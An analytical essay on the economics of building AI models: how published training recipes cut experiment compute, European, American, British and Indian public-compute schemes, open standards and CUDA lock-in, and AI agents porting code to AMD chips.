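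That model comes close to the best open-weight models on some office and software tasks but trails badly in science. On Toolathlon, which tests how well a model uses software tools, it scores 65.3, against 59.9 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and 71.6 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, it scores 70.2, against 77.9 for GLM-5.2 and 80.5 for Sonnet 5. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, it scores 8.6, against 20.9 for GLM-5.2 and 16.9 for Sonnet 5. IFM ran some of these tests itself, and Sonnet 5 is not Anthropic's strongest model, so the gap to the frontier is larger than these scores show.

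Marin, a project that began at Stanford, publishes its work as it happens. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, call it an "open lab", and its public record includes failed experiments. When the error on its 32-billion-parameter model kept jumping during training, outsiders wrote in with advice. By Marin's account, some said the run was doomed, while others thought the jumps looked acceptable. On most days one person kept the run going, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

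Marin later trained a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) describes how the team publicly predicted the model's final loss (its average error in guessing the next token) before training began. The team predicted 2.252, and the actual loss was slightly lower. The run used about 10²³ operations, roughly a tenth of the compute for Olmo 3's main pretraining run. A developer who can predict results this well does not need to train a large model several times to find out which version works, and anyone can check Marin's method.

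### How published methods save compute

Developers train many models to decide how to do the final training run. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, added up the compute behind the Olmo 3 family. The final runs, for every version at both sizes, took 1,485,329 GPU-hours. Experiments, including failed runs and searches for good settings, took 6,849,712, or 82% of the total. Experiments took only about half the compute for an earlier series of Ai2 models, which had fewer training stages to tune. The Olmo 3 figures exclude another 4.9 million hours on AMD chips in the Frontier supercomputer, where Ai2 generated training data.

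Companies show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. They put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, whose stock-market filings cover slightly later periods.

A newcomer who can read the results of somebody else's experiments does not have to pay for all of them again. If s is the share it can skip, then:

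GPU-hours needed = final runs + (1 − s) × experiments

Suppose the newcomer wants a family of models like Olmo 3, and rents the same chips at $2 an hour.

| Share of experiments skipped | GPU-hours | Cost | Days on 1,024 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.34 million | $16.7 million | 339 |
| Half | 4.91 million | $9.8 million | 200 |
| 80% | 2.86 million | $5.7 million | 116 |
| All | 1.49 million | $3.0 million | 60 |

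Skipping half the experiments cuts the bill by 41%. If the newcomer still spent the full $16.7 million, it could put the 3.4 million GPU-hours it saved into its final runs, giving them 3.3 times as much compute.

How much of Ai2's work a newcomer can skip depends on how different a model it wants. It could skip all of it only by copying Ai2 exactly, in which case it could simply download Olmo 3 for free. A group that wants a model for Swahili, or that uses a different make of chip, will have to repeat some of the work. It may want to repeat some anyway, because teams learn to train models by running experiments.

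The possible savings are largest in the later stages of training. Experiments took 68.5% of the compute for pretraining, but 97.5% for the middle stage and choosing the data mixture, and more than 91% for every part of post-training. These shares and the size of the final runs imply that more than half of all experimental compute went to the stages after pretraining. Published recipes are weakest for those stages. Nathan Lambert, who led much of Olmo's post-training, wrote when he left Ai2 in 2026 that fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind "as they ever have been" and falling further back (*Farewell Ai2*, Interconnects).

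It is harder to show that followers actually run fewer experiments. If they do, final training runs should take up a larger share of research compute at these companies than at OpenAI. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai hardly does. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training compute they could estimate only very roughly, though this figure is probably too low. With three companies and wide error bars, they call the evidence inconclusive. Even a company that does run fewer experiments may have learned from rumours or from distilling a closed model rather than from published papers.

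### Outsiders who built on published recipes

Marin's first large model shows what published work makes possible. For this 8-billion-parameter model, Marin borrowed the method for the middle stage of training from Ai2's Olmo 2 and used Nemotron-CC, a large collection of web text that Nvidia had published. According to Marin, it was the first open-source model of that size to outperform Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Marin trained the model from scratch, so the group reached level four using published methods and data, but it still needed chips, which Google supplied.

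Published designs also let people do research at a much smaller scale. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose the proportions of different kinds of text in training data, used Olmo 2's design to train 6,144 models with 30 million to 100 million parameters each. Each model took 0.2 to 1.7 GPU-hours, and together they took about 3,900, or less than $8,000 at $2 an hour. The study then tested its findings on models with up to 4 billion parameters. The whole project, including failed jobs, used about 51,000 GPU-hours, which is less than 1% of what Ai2 used on experiments for Olmo 3. A university group can afford that. Data mixing is also one of the areas where Ai2's own experiments used the most compute relative to the final run.

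Ai2 lists other findings that outsiders made with its data and checkpoints, including gaps in a model's medical knowledge, when reasoning abilities emerged during training, and passages that a model had copied from human writers. Most of these findings are about existing models, but it is harder to say how many new builders they have produced.

### Lambert's argument about ecosystems

Savings can add up when many developers publish. The main example in *How open model ecosystems compound* (Lambert, 2026) is China, where the leading developers release their weights and write unusually thorough technical reports. When one of them shows that an idea works, the others can adopt it without running all the same experiments. Lambert thinks this could let Chinese companies keep building for longer than outsiders expect, given how much less they have to spend.

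Suppose five developers each need 100 units of compute to build a model, 80 of them for experiments, and half of that experimental compute goes to experiments that all five run. If they divide the common experiments equally and share the results, each uses 8 units on them instead of 40, and the compute each needs for a model falls from 100 units to 68. They can save again on the next generation of models, which they can build on what all five have learned.

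Lambert himself points out that the comparison with open-source software has limits. Users of open-source software share the cost of maintaining it by finding and fixing bugs, but users of an open model rarely improve the original, and its developer pays for almost everything. Companies also tend to improve open tools privately and keep the better versions, so the public ones fall behind. In May 2026 he knew of no truly open recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models, the design that most of the largest open models use. Ai2 has since filled part of this gap with Olmo-core 3, a set of tools for training large models of this kind.

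Lambert thinks these developers are unlikely to go further and share a single pretrained model for now, because each company gets its best results by fitting the model closely to its own chips, data and software, all of which keep changing. He still expects open developers to have to form a consortium eventually, as the cost of competing at the frontier grows beyond what any one of them can pay.

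### Data that developers cannot publish

Copyright is the main practical obstacle to fully open models. Under European Union law, a developer may copy protected text to train a model but may not pass the text on to others. A 2024 article on All Things Open argues that requiring every open model to come with its training data would therefore push developers to break the law or use much smaller data sets. The requirement would also rule out open models trained on private material such as medical records. For these reasons, the Open Source Initiative settled on requiring information about the training data rather than the data itself.

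Several projects have nevertheless published data on a large scale. Ai2 released the more than 5 trillion tokens it used to train the largest Olmicro model. Marin built the Delphi series of models to study how performance grows with size, and published programs that rebuild the exact training mixture from public data sets. Marin therefore does not have to host the text, but anyone repeating the work depends on others to keep hosting it.

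Publishing the training data may leave a model knowing less, because its developer has to leave out books, journals and anything else it cannot share. The test results for K2 Horizon give a little evidence on this. The largest K2 Horizon model answers 23% of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge, compared with 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. But GLM-5.2, whose developer has not published its data, gets only 24%, so these omissions are probably not the main reason for K2 Horizon's lower score.

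Privacy is a harder obstacle to sharing data. A hospital cannot publish its patients' records, and a good description of them will not help a newcomer who has no patient data. Researchers can still publish their method, but only groups with similar data can use it.

### Labs that publish less

The companies whose research would teach others the most have good reasons not to publish it. Denain and Wu note that if most research compute goes to finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer could get the same results for a fraction of the cost. A leading company therefore loses more by publishing methods that save more compute.

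Lambert believes that AI research is moving behind closed doors, and says that many people who had wanted to become professors are joining companies instead. This is his observation from inside the field, and he gives no count of papers. Many of the compute figures missing from Epoch AI's database are for the newest leading models, which also suggests that research is becoming more closed, but compute is only one of the things developers can disclose. The Chinese technical reports that Lambert praises are evidence that some strong developers still publish a great deal.

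If the frontier companies stop publishing, other researchers can either wait for ideas to leak out or pay for the experiments themselves. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues for the second option. He proposes a "research commons" where leading scientists from many institutions could work in the open and near the frontier without joining one of a few secretive companies. It would need compute on the scale of the frontier companies, engineers and other support staff, access to the best models, and money from governments, philanthropists and business. Konwinski takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously, but argues that fields such as aviation and medicine became safer because many people could look for mistakes and correct them.

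Konwinski's precedent is the early internet, which stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee chose to design it that way. It is an encouraging example of what a few decisions can do, but a network protocol costs almost nothing to copy, while each new frontier model costs billions of dollars to develop. Konwinski accepts that even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest companies. He hopes that having less money will push its researchers towards new designs and safety techniques that the companies overlook.

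The Olmo 3 figures suggest that if shared knowledge let a group skip every experiment, it would have 5.6 times as much compute for its final runs as a group that had to do them all. Yet according to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in a year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Shared knowledge could therefore make up only part of the difference, and a commons that hopes to work at the frontier will also need someone to pay for a large number of chips.

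## The case for publicly funded compute

Governments have bought supercomputers for decades, mostly for weather forecasting, physics and defence. Advocates of public compute want them to do something similar for AI, so that universities, small firms and public bodies can do work they could not otherwise afford. In *Computing Commons*, Davies and Vipra (2025) surveyed such schemes for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts in Canada, the EU, India, the UK and the US.

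The argument starts from how the market allocates chips. Anyone can copy a published method, but a chip can do only one job at a time, and in a market the highest bidder chooses the job. A company that expects to sell its model can justify paying $3 for an hour on an H100. A university group studying why such models invent facts will publish its answer and earn nothing from it, so it drops out at a lower price, even though every developer would benefit from the answer.

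According to Davies and Vipra, universities are already locked out of much of the research on large models. Ambitious researchers move to companies that have the chips, so fewer independent people remain to check those companies' claims. Start-ups and non-profits often have ideas they cannot afford to test. Advocates think public compute would let all these groups choose their own aims, rather than work on whatever an investor or corporate sponsor will pay for.

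One reason for governments to provide computing time, rather than grants for renting chips, is that a government can buy on better terms. It can sign a five-year contract at the lower long-term price and divide the time among hundreds of users who couldn't make that commitment themselves. It can also reserve a large block of connected chips for one big job at a time.

Grants for renting chips also do less good when chips are scarce. If every laboratory in a country gets such a grant and the supply of chips stays the same, part of the money goes into higher rental prices. Building public machines only partly avoids this, because governments buy from the same few manufacturers as everyone else. Some of Davies and Vipra's interviewees warned that governments weaken their bargaining position when they shop only for AI hardware.

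### Four aims

Governments usually want public compute to serve several aims at once, and these aims can conflict. Suppose a government has a million GPU-hours to allocate, about as much as the larger Olmo 3 model took. If its aim is research, it might give 200 university groups 5,000 hours each. If its aim is industrial growth, it might give them all to one promising start-up and let the company keep its model secret, as long as it hires people and pays taxes.

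In this debate, sovereignty means a country's ability to build and run AI without depending on foreign companies or governments. For sovereignty, who owns and controls the data centre matters as much as who uses it. A government interested mainly in public benefit would look for useful work that no company will pay for, such as a speech model for a language with few speakers, and want the result free for everyone.

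Davies and Vipra found that most of the schemes they studied mainly serve researchers, and that applications in the public interest remain neglected. They also see a tension between national competitiveness and public benefit. A government trying to catch up with the leading companies may end up paying those same companies for the equipment.

Davies and Vipra count a scheme as public compute if government money pays for it. Supporters of "public AI" ask for more, and *Computing Commons* sets out several of their proposals. The Mozilla Foundation, which supported the project, wants public AI to produce goods everyone can use, put people's needs first (especially those the market serves badly), and prioritize uses that companies neglect. The Public AI Network wants universal, affordable access to the most important capabilities, ultimate public control over development, and funding that keeps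 the results available permanently. Common Wealth, a think tank, wants the public to own AI itself. A voucher that a start-up spends with Amazon to train a secret model is public compute under Davies and Vipra's definition but would probably meet none of these other tests.

### Three ways to provide the compute

Public compute programs in the EU and the US follow three main designs. The state can own the machines, broker access to machines that others own, or buy time at a private site.

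| | EU AI Factories | US NAIRR pilot | EU AI Gigafactories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | A share of up to €4.1 billion from the EU, at least matched by member countries | $30 million in federal money and $80 million in private contributions | €1 billion from the EU now and perhaps €4 billion later, at least matched by member countries |
| Owner of the hardware | Public bodies | The agencies and companies that contribute it | Consortia led by industry |
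| Who can use the public share | European researchers, companies and public bodies | Mainly American researchers | European public bodies, researchers and companies |
| Who allots the time | An EU body for about half, national governments for the rest | Reviewers, on merit | An EU body for the EU's share, each government for its own |
| What users give back | Publication, for research projects | Open science, with the details unsettled | For open-model projects, a widely available model |

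#### State-owned machines: the AI Factories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is an EU body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together. According to EuroHPC's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), it oversees 19 AI Factories (public supercomputing centres with AI hardware and support staff) and 13 smaller "antennas". The €4.1 billion in the table is the limit on the EU's basic contribution to all of EuroHPC's work, including quantum computers.

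Companies apply to EuroHPC for computing time in one of three tiers. When the tiers opened in 2025, Playground offered up to 5,000 GPU-hours, Fast Lane up to 50,000, and Large Scale more than 50,000. EuroHPC handles requests for the two smaller tiers in the order they arrive and has experts compare requests for the largest. Academic researchers apply through separate calls. Start-ups and small firms pay nothing for the computing time or for help from the centres' staff.

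At $2 per GPU-hour, a full Playground grant is worth $10,000 and a full Fast Lane grant $100,000. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on 100 million tokens takes about 18 GPU-hours, so even a Playground user could fine-tune it hundreds of times with different data. The Fast Lane limit is almost exactly the total compute used in the *LinMix* study of data mixing. Anyone who wants to train a model like Olmo 3 from scratch has to compete in the Large Scale tier.

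Staff support matters because many applicants don't know how to run a job on hundreds of chips. Davies and Vipra found that this support is often as important as the hardware, and that most researchers and start-ups need only a small cluster for development work. If that is right, a government can help many people adapt models at fairly low cost.

#### Brokered machines: the NAIRR pilot

The US National Science Foundation leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which relies mostly on existing machines. Federal agencies offer time on their supercomputers, while companies contribute cloud credits, hardware, technical support and access to their AI models. Researchers submit project proposals, reviewers judge them on merit, and successful applicants get time or credit with one of the contributors. The pilot also runs training and outreach for smaller and less well-known institutions.

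This design is quick to start and gives researchers a choice of equipment, but the federal government contributed only 27% of the $110 million. Much of the private share came in kind, and a cloud credit usually costs the company less than its face value, so the real total is probably lower. Companies can also stop contributing, and researchers who have learned to use one company's cloud may well become its customers when their credits run out. Davies and Vipra think the pilot's emphasis on open science is a good start on what users should give back, but say the details still need work.

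#### Bought time: the AI Gigafactories

The EU's planned AI Gigafactories are meant to be large enough to train frontier models, with at least three times as many chips as the best AI Factory. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) puts the cost of each at €4–5 billion or more. Consortia led by industry will pay to build and run them, and the EU and national governments will commit in advance to buying some of the computing time. The call is for four medium-sized sites (Lot 1) and three large ones (Lot 2).

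| | Lot 1, per site | Lot 2, per site |
|---|---|---|
| EU money in phase 1 (firm) | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money in phase 2 (not yet approved) | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Minimum match by member countries | equal to the EU's | equal to the EU's |
| EU total for all sites in the lot | up to €2 billion | up to €3 billion |

The EU's share cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, so a large site would have to spend at least €5.9 billion on equipment to receive the full €1 billion from the EU. Buildings and running costs don't count towards that total, and the consortium has to cover them. Payments for phase 1 begin when the site opens and continue for five years. Phase 2 depends on the EU's budget for 2028–2034, which governments have yet to agree on.

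In phase 1, a large site gets €400 million from the EU and national governments together. If an hour on one H100-equivalent chip costs €2, that pays for roughly 200 million hours, or about 4,600 chips running day and night for five years. The site must have at least 40,000 chips, so the public would get around 11% of its capacity and the consortium could sell the rest. A large discount would raise the public share, but the price must also cover software and support, which would lower the share.

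EuroHPC originally planned to let bidders ask for the public money up front instead. In return, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026), which created the scheme's legal basis, would have given EuroHPC ownership of part of the equipment for at least five years. Paying only for working machines protects taxpayers if a site is never finished. But the public will own nothing when the contract ends, and will have to buy computing time again at whatever the price is then.

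EuroHPC's governing board will set the rules for the EU's share of the computing time. EuroHPC JU explained in answers to governments before the call that each country will manage and allocate its own share, but governments have no part in choosing the winning consortia. Access to the EU's share is free for public bodies, for companies doing EU-funded research, and for small and fast-growing firms working on their own innovations. The board must also act if some kinds of users get far too much or too little time compared with demand.

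Some of the EU's computing time may go, free of charge, to European projects that build "open-frontier" models. EuroHPC would choose the projects through an EU-wide competition, and the winners would have to make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe. This is the scheme's clearest link between public compute and open release, although the relevant article does not specify whether developers must publish their training data as well as the weights.

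A user who needs thousands of chips at once may still have to wait. Public jobs share the machines with commercial customers' jobs, and the consortium has to provide a single large block for a major training run only "on a best-efforts basis". This could be a serious weakness in a scheme meant to support frontier training, because such a run needs all its chips at the same time and can't rely on spare hours scattered over five years.

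Much of the time is also not meant for building models at all. EuroHPC JU divides the services it will buy into three layers:

- Layer 1 gives expert users managed access to the chips, storage and networks.
- Layer 2 adds ready-made software for training and fine-tuning models.
- Layer 3 provides finished models and services such as translation, for public administrations and small firms that have no AI developers.

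At first, half of the public time at Lot 1 sites and 40% at Lot 2 sites will go to Layer 3, though later contracts can change these shares. Layer 3 can help a town hall summarise its planning files, for example, but it spreads the use of AI without much changing the number of builders.

### Who the gigafactories will serve

The consortium has to find customers for most of a site's capacity. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the most likely customers include the American hyperscalers whose dominance the scheme is supposed to reduce. The tender rules allow hyperscalers to be "anchor customers", large early buyers whose contracts make a site commercially viable, and the services they run there may be exempt from the general sovereignty conditions.

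Some safeguards remain. An entity under European control must lead each consortium, European staff must run the core systems, and user screening covers all of a site's capacity, including any that a hyperscaler resells. Bidders must also explain how they will widen their customer base over time. In March 2026, the German AI industry association KI Bundesverband (2026) had asked for a stricter rule that would exclude any consortium in which non-European hyperscalers held a dominant or controlling position. The final rules still allow companies from many other countries to join.

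Allowing large foreign customers may be a reasonable way to get the sites built. Public money alone would pay for much smaller machines, and EuroHPC expects the scheme to attract more than €20 billion of private investment. But if a hyperscaler ends up renting most of a site, Europe will have gained a local data centre and a modest number of computing hours for its researchers, but not an independent AI industry. Open Future also questions whether European developers will want such large facilities. By building them ahead of demand, the EU steers developers towards the kind of AI that needs them.

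The call is behind schedule. EuroHPC opened it on July 30, 2026, with bids due on November 12. In October the European Commission moved the deadline to December 3 after no bids had come in, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is weak evidence about interest in the scheme, since the original deadline was still three weeks away and bidders for such large contracts have good reason to wait.

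A more worrying delay followed on November 5, when EuroHPC moved the deadline for Lot 1 to February 4, 2027, because some governments needed more time to complete their budget procedures and commit their share of the money. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) confirms that Lot 2 kept its deadline of December 3, so bidding for the three large sites has now closed. Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain are backing Lot 2, according to Agence Europe. A site has up to 18 months to open after its consortium signs a contract, so the first sites may not be running until the second half of 2028.

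Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton plan to bid as one such consortium. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want to run sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden as a single facility. Nokia would supply the network between the sites, and the cloud companies Nscale and Verda would provide the software for training and running models. All four countries back Lot 1, so the group probably has until February to bid.

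### Britain and India

Britain mostly follows the first design. Its AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol built for AI, and allocates computing time mainly to academics, based on the merit of their projects. Two British machines illustrate the risks of state ownership. ARCHER2, a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, uses only general-purpose processors (CPUs), and some people now call it the "wrong bet" because AI research needs GPUs. In 2024 a new government cancelled the second, a much larger machine that would have cost about £900 million. Ministers announced a new supercomputer for Edinburgh the following year. A research group cannot plan around a machine that may be cancelled after the next election, and the people Davies and Vipra interviewed complained that British scientists have to keep making the case for national facilities from the beginning.

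India relies more on subsidies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) lists $600 million in GPU subsidies for companies, start-ups and universities. Approved users choose the type of chip or cloud service they need, then apply for help with the bill. The government doesn't have to guess which hardware people will want, and private providers carry much of the risk if demand falls. The government forbids users to resell the computing time, because they could otherwise rent chips at the subsidised price and resell the time at the market price.

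This suits a country with many small developers and limited money for large machines. It does less for sovereignty, because the chips still come from abroad and the government has little control over the data centres. Davies and Vipra warn that in some subsidy schemes the government pays part of the bill when a large domestic company buys from a large foreign one.

### What advocates disagree about

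Advocates disagree about how to choose users. Peer review gives computing time to the projects that experts think most promising, which makes sense when a single project may use a million dollars' worth. But it is slow, and it favours people who already know how to write a good application. Davies and Vipra found that schemes sometimes fail to reach their intended users and keep serving a small circle who are used to public machines. Taking requests in the order they arrive is quicker and easier for beginners, though it favours whoever hears about the scheme first. Using both methods, as the AI Factories do, seems most sensible, since little is lost if 5,000 hours go to the wrong project.

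They also disagree about whether users should pay. Free compute time attracts people who don't need it, and even a low price makes applicants think about how much to request. But charging also favours those with more money, which is the problem public compute is meant to correct. Some Chinese cities give AI start-ups and researchers vouchers that cut the cost of compute by 40–50%. With a discount of that size, the $2.75 million Olmo 3 run would still cost its developers between $1.4 million and $1.65 million. The discount would help a start-up with investors, but few university departments could pay the rest.

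The argument over commercial users is harder to settle. A start-up that receives 500,000 GPU-hours is getting about $1 million worth of compute, and if it keeps the resulting model secret, most of the benefit goes to its owners. Davies and Vipra call this problem "value capture". They suggest asking users to publish their findings and share the models they train, while letting them sell products based on the work. Some companies would then stay away because competitors could download their models. The state could instead take a small stake in the company or a share of its profits, but few of the schemes they studied do either. A stake or profit share suits a government that mainly wants growth, but one that wants more people to be able to build AI should care more about getting the model released.

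Finally, some advocates want users and the wider public to help run the machines. Each gigafactory will have a public governance body that must approve changes of ownership or purpose and any sensitive deals with foreign customers. Its members will represent only the European Commission and the governments funding the project. Davies and Vipra propose independent advisory bodies that include academics, civil society groups and smaller companies, with published criteria for awards and rules on conflicts of interest. The conflict-of-interest rules would be essential, because the academics and companies best qualified to judge applications will often be applying for time too.

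## The case for open standards, and who controls them

Governments can buy chips, but researchers also need software that runs on them. LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, has thousands of AMD GPUs, but most AI developers write for Nvidia's first. A research group that wins time on such a machine may spend months adapting its programs before it can train anything. Ideally, common technical standards would make this work unnecessary.

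Advocates of open standards usually point to the internet. Any network can join it, whatever equipment it uses, as long as it passes on small addressed packets of data in an agreed format. The web adds a standard for how browsers request pages and how servers send them. When Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998, they could offer their search engine to anyone on the web without laying cables, writing a browser or getting a telephone company's permission. On closed online services such as CompuServe, a business needed a deal with the service's owner before it could reach customers.

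The same reasoning applies to AI. If existing training programs ran on any chip, a new chip maker would only have to make a good chip. Similarly, a new developer would only need a good model if customers could switch models without rewriting their products. Without common interfaces, newcomers have to build much of the surrounding system themselves or persuade others to adapt to their product.

Open protocols make it cheaper to enter a market, but they don't determine how many companies survive in it. Google started on the open web and ended up with around 90% of the world's searches.

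### What lock-in costs

Suppose a team rents 100 Nvidia chips all year at $2 an hour. Its yearly bill, B, is 100 × 8,760 × $2, or $1.75 million. Another company offers chips that would do the same work for less, but the team would first have to port its software, that is, rewrite and test it for the new chips. If this takes three engineers eight months, and each costs $300,000 a year, the one-off cost, C, is $600,000. The team gains from moving only if

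s × B × T > C

where s is the share of the bill it would save and T is the number of years it expects to use the new chips. Over one year, s has to be more than 34%. The current supplier can therefore charge up to half as much again as its competitor and still keep the customer.

| Chips rented | Yearly bill | Discount needed if porting costs $600,000 | Discount needed if porting costs $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
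| 100 | $1.75 million | 34% | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | $17.5 million | 3.4% | 0.34% |
| 10,000 | $175 million | 0.34% | 0.03% |

Lock-in is worst for small developers, because rewriting a program costs about the same however many chips will run it, while the saving from switching grows with the number of chips. The difference is somewhat smaller than the table shows, since large companies usually have more software to rewrite. Even so, anything that makes porting much cheaper should help newcomers more than established companies.

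Changing models involves a similar calculation, but most of the cost is in testing. Instructions that a company has refined for one model may work badly with another, so the company has to check every product that depends on them.

### The layers, from chips to contracts

Standards for AI cover very different things, and some do much more than others for people who want to build models.

| Layer | Proprietary or dominant option | Open alternatives | Whom it mainly helps |
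|---|---|---|---|
| Chip programming | Nvidia's CUDA | PyTorch, Triton, AMD's ROCm | Builders |
| Links between chips | Nvidia's NVLink and InfiniBand | UALink, Ultra Ethernet | Builders of large models, through data-centre owners |
| Model files | Few left | Safetensors, GGUF | People who adapt models or build on them |
| Training environments | In-house systems | OpenEnv | Builders, in post-training |
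| Serving interfaces | Each provider's own | Open Responses | Mainly users |
| Agent protocols | Each product's own connectors | MCP, A2A | Mainly users |
| Cloud contracts | Exit fees and long notice periods | The EU's Data Act | Both |

#### Chip programming

A GPU runs small programs called kernels, each of which does one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. A good kernel divides the work among thousands of parallel threads and keeps data in the chip's small, fast memory for as long as possible. The best way to do this depends on the chip. For example, Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32 and AMD's data-centre GPUs in groups of 64, so a kernel that is fast on one may be slow on the other.

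CUDA, which Nvidia introduced in 2006, is the software for writing and running these programs on Nvidia's chips. It includes ready-made code for common AI tasks, debugging tools, and software that coordinates thousands of chips in training. Companies have written millions of lines of their own code on top of it. Internal Amazon documents described CUDA as a major obstacle to the adoption of Amazon's own AI chips, according to 凤凰网科技's *英伟达护城河告急* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider reporting.

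The open alternatives work in different ways. ROCm, AMD's mostly open-source equivalent, includes commands so similar to CUDA's that a tool can translate much CUDA code automatically, though the result may run slowly until someone tunes it. PyTorch, which began at Meta and now belongs to a foundation, lets a developer specify an operation such as matrix multiplication once, then picks a suitable kernel for the chip. Triton, from OpenAI, is a simpler language for writing new kernels, and its compiler handles many details that differ between chips.

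A team that fine-tunes a well-known model may therefore never work directly with CUDA, because others have already written the kernels it needs for several makes of chip. A team that invents a new kind of model has to write its own kernels, so the people doing the most original work depend most on CUDA. But Ai2 trained its first OLMo model twice, once on Nvidia chips and once on LUMI's AMD chips, and reported in 2024 that the two versions performed almost identically. This is good evidence that a non-profit can train from scratch on either make of chip, although Ai2 has more engineers than most university groups.

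An open specification is not enough by itself. OpenCL, an open standard for programming chips from different manufacturers, came out in 2008 with the support of Apple, AMD and Nvidia. AI developers mostly ignored it, because Nvidia kept improving CUDA's libraries and nobody did as much for OpenCL.

#### Links between chips

During training, each group of chips works on different text, and the groups then have to combine their corrections to the weights. For a model with 32 billion parameters, at 16 bits per correction, that is 64 gigabytes at each of many thousands of steps, and expensive chips sit idle if the links between groups are slow.

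Nvidia's NVLink connects up to 72 of its chips in one rack closely enough that programs can treat them almost as a single chip. AMD, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others are backing UALink as an open alternative, and in April 2025 they published the first version, which allows up to 1,024 chips. Ultra Ethernet, which followed that June, adapts ordinary network technology to connect much larger numbers of chips across a data centre.

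These standards mostly help whoever equips a data centre. A start-up that rents its chips would benefit only if competition among equipment makers lowered the rent, and an open specification doesn't guarantee that competition. InfiniBand, the fast network in many AI clusters, has been an open standard since 2000, but few companies made the equipment, and in 2020 Nvidia bought the dominant one, Mellanox.

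#### Files, training environments and serving interfaces

Openness has gone furthest in model files. A file in the safetensors format, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022, starts with a list of the names, sizes and positions of the model's matrices, followed by the weights themselves. Almost any program for running or fine-tuning models can read it. Unlike an older format that many researchers used, it cannot contain hidden code that runs when somebody opens the file. The format doesn't describe how to calculate with the weights, so when a developer changes a model's design, someone still has to add the new design to each program.

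A newer project, OpenEnv, deals with reinforcement learning. Training an agent takes many practice environments, each with tasks, tools and a way of scoring the results, and developers often build them for only one training system. OpenEnv packages environments so that different training systems can use them, according to Agentic AI Foundation (2026), an announcement by a non-profit that looks after shared software for AI agents. Published recipes are weakest for post-training, so a stock of reusable environments could save small developers a good deal of work. Hugging Face contributed OpenEnv to the foundation only in October 2026, so it is too early to tell how many developers will share their best environments.

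The same announcement covered Open Responses, a common format for sending requests to models. Jones points out in *What Open Responses changes for AI developers* that Anthropic's interface expects a prompt under "messages", while Google's uses "contents" and "parts", so an application that supports both needs separate code for each. With the common format, a developer can switch models by changing two settings, the address and the model's name. Databricks and Vercel already accept requests in this format and translate them for several companies' models.

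Jones is a vice-president of the foundation that hosts the project, but her technical point is sound and easy to check. People who use models benefit most. New developers benefit too, because a customer can try their model in an afternoon. OpenAI also gains something, because the format is based on its interface and only its competitors need translators.

#### The right to leave a cloud provider

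The EU's Data Act has regulated the contracts and fees for changing cloud provider since September 2025. A provider can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and then normally has 30 days to help move the customer's data and applications. From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge for the move at all, including for copying the data out.

These fees add little to the cost of training a language model. The 5.5 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's main pretraining run come to about 22 terabytes of text, at four bytes per token. At typical list prices of $50 to $90 per terabyte, copying that text out of a cloud would cost less than $2,000, compared with $2.75 million for training the model. But a company with 10 petabytes of training video would save $500,000 or more without the fees. The law cannot make CUDA code run on another company's chips. Providers may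 also still be able to charge customers for ending a long contract early, which matters because the cheapest compute comes with commitments of several years.

### AI-written code and CUDA

Coding agents may make AI software portable between different makers' chips, which standards never managed. At an AMD conference in July 2026, Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, said one engineer had set Claude to work getting a leading Anthropic model running on AMD's MI355 chips. Claude worked mostly unattended over the weekend, and by Monday the engineer had a graph showing steadily rising performance. According to 李's *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, the team had expected a big project.

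Anthropic gave more detail in November. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that the work took around three days instead of up to 12 months, and that the model wrote almost all the kernels on its own. The similar times suggest that both accounts describe the same job.

That job was prompt processing for one model. In this part of inference, the chip processes all of the user's text at once, which places different demands on it than generating the answer one token at a time. Training is harder still, because the software also has to calculate corrections and keep thousands of chips synchronized for weeks, and a small numerical error can ruin the run. "Up to 12 months" is also the longest time Anthropic might have needed, so the usual saving is smaller than the comparison implies.

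Both companies want customers to believe that leaving Nvidia is easy. AMD has pledged to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which plans to install two gigawatts of AMD's chips. The two companies will also use Claude to speed up work on AMD's software (Evertiq, *Anthropic to deploy 2 gigawatts of AMD Instinct MI450 chips*, 2026). Anthropic's decision to buy so many of the chips is better evidence than its account of the weekend, because it would lose a lot of money if its models ran badly on them.

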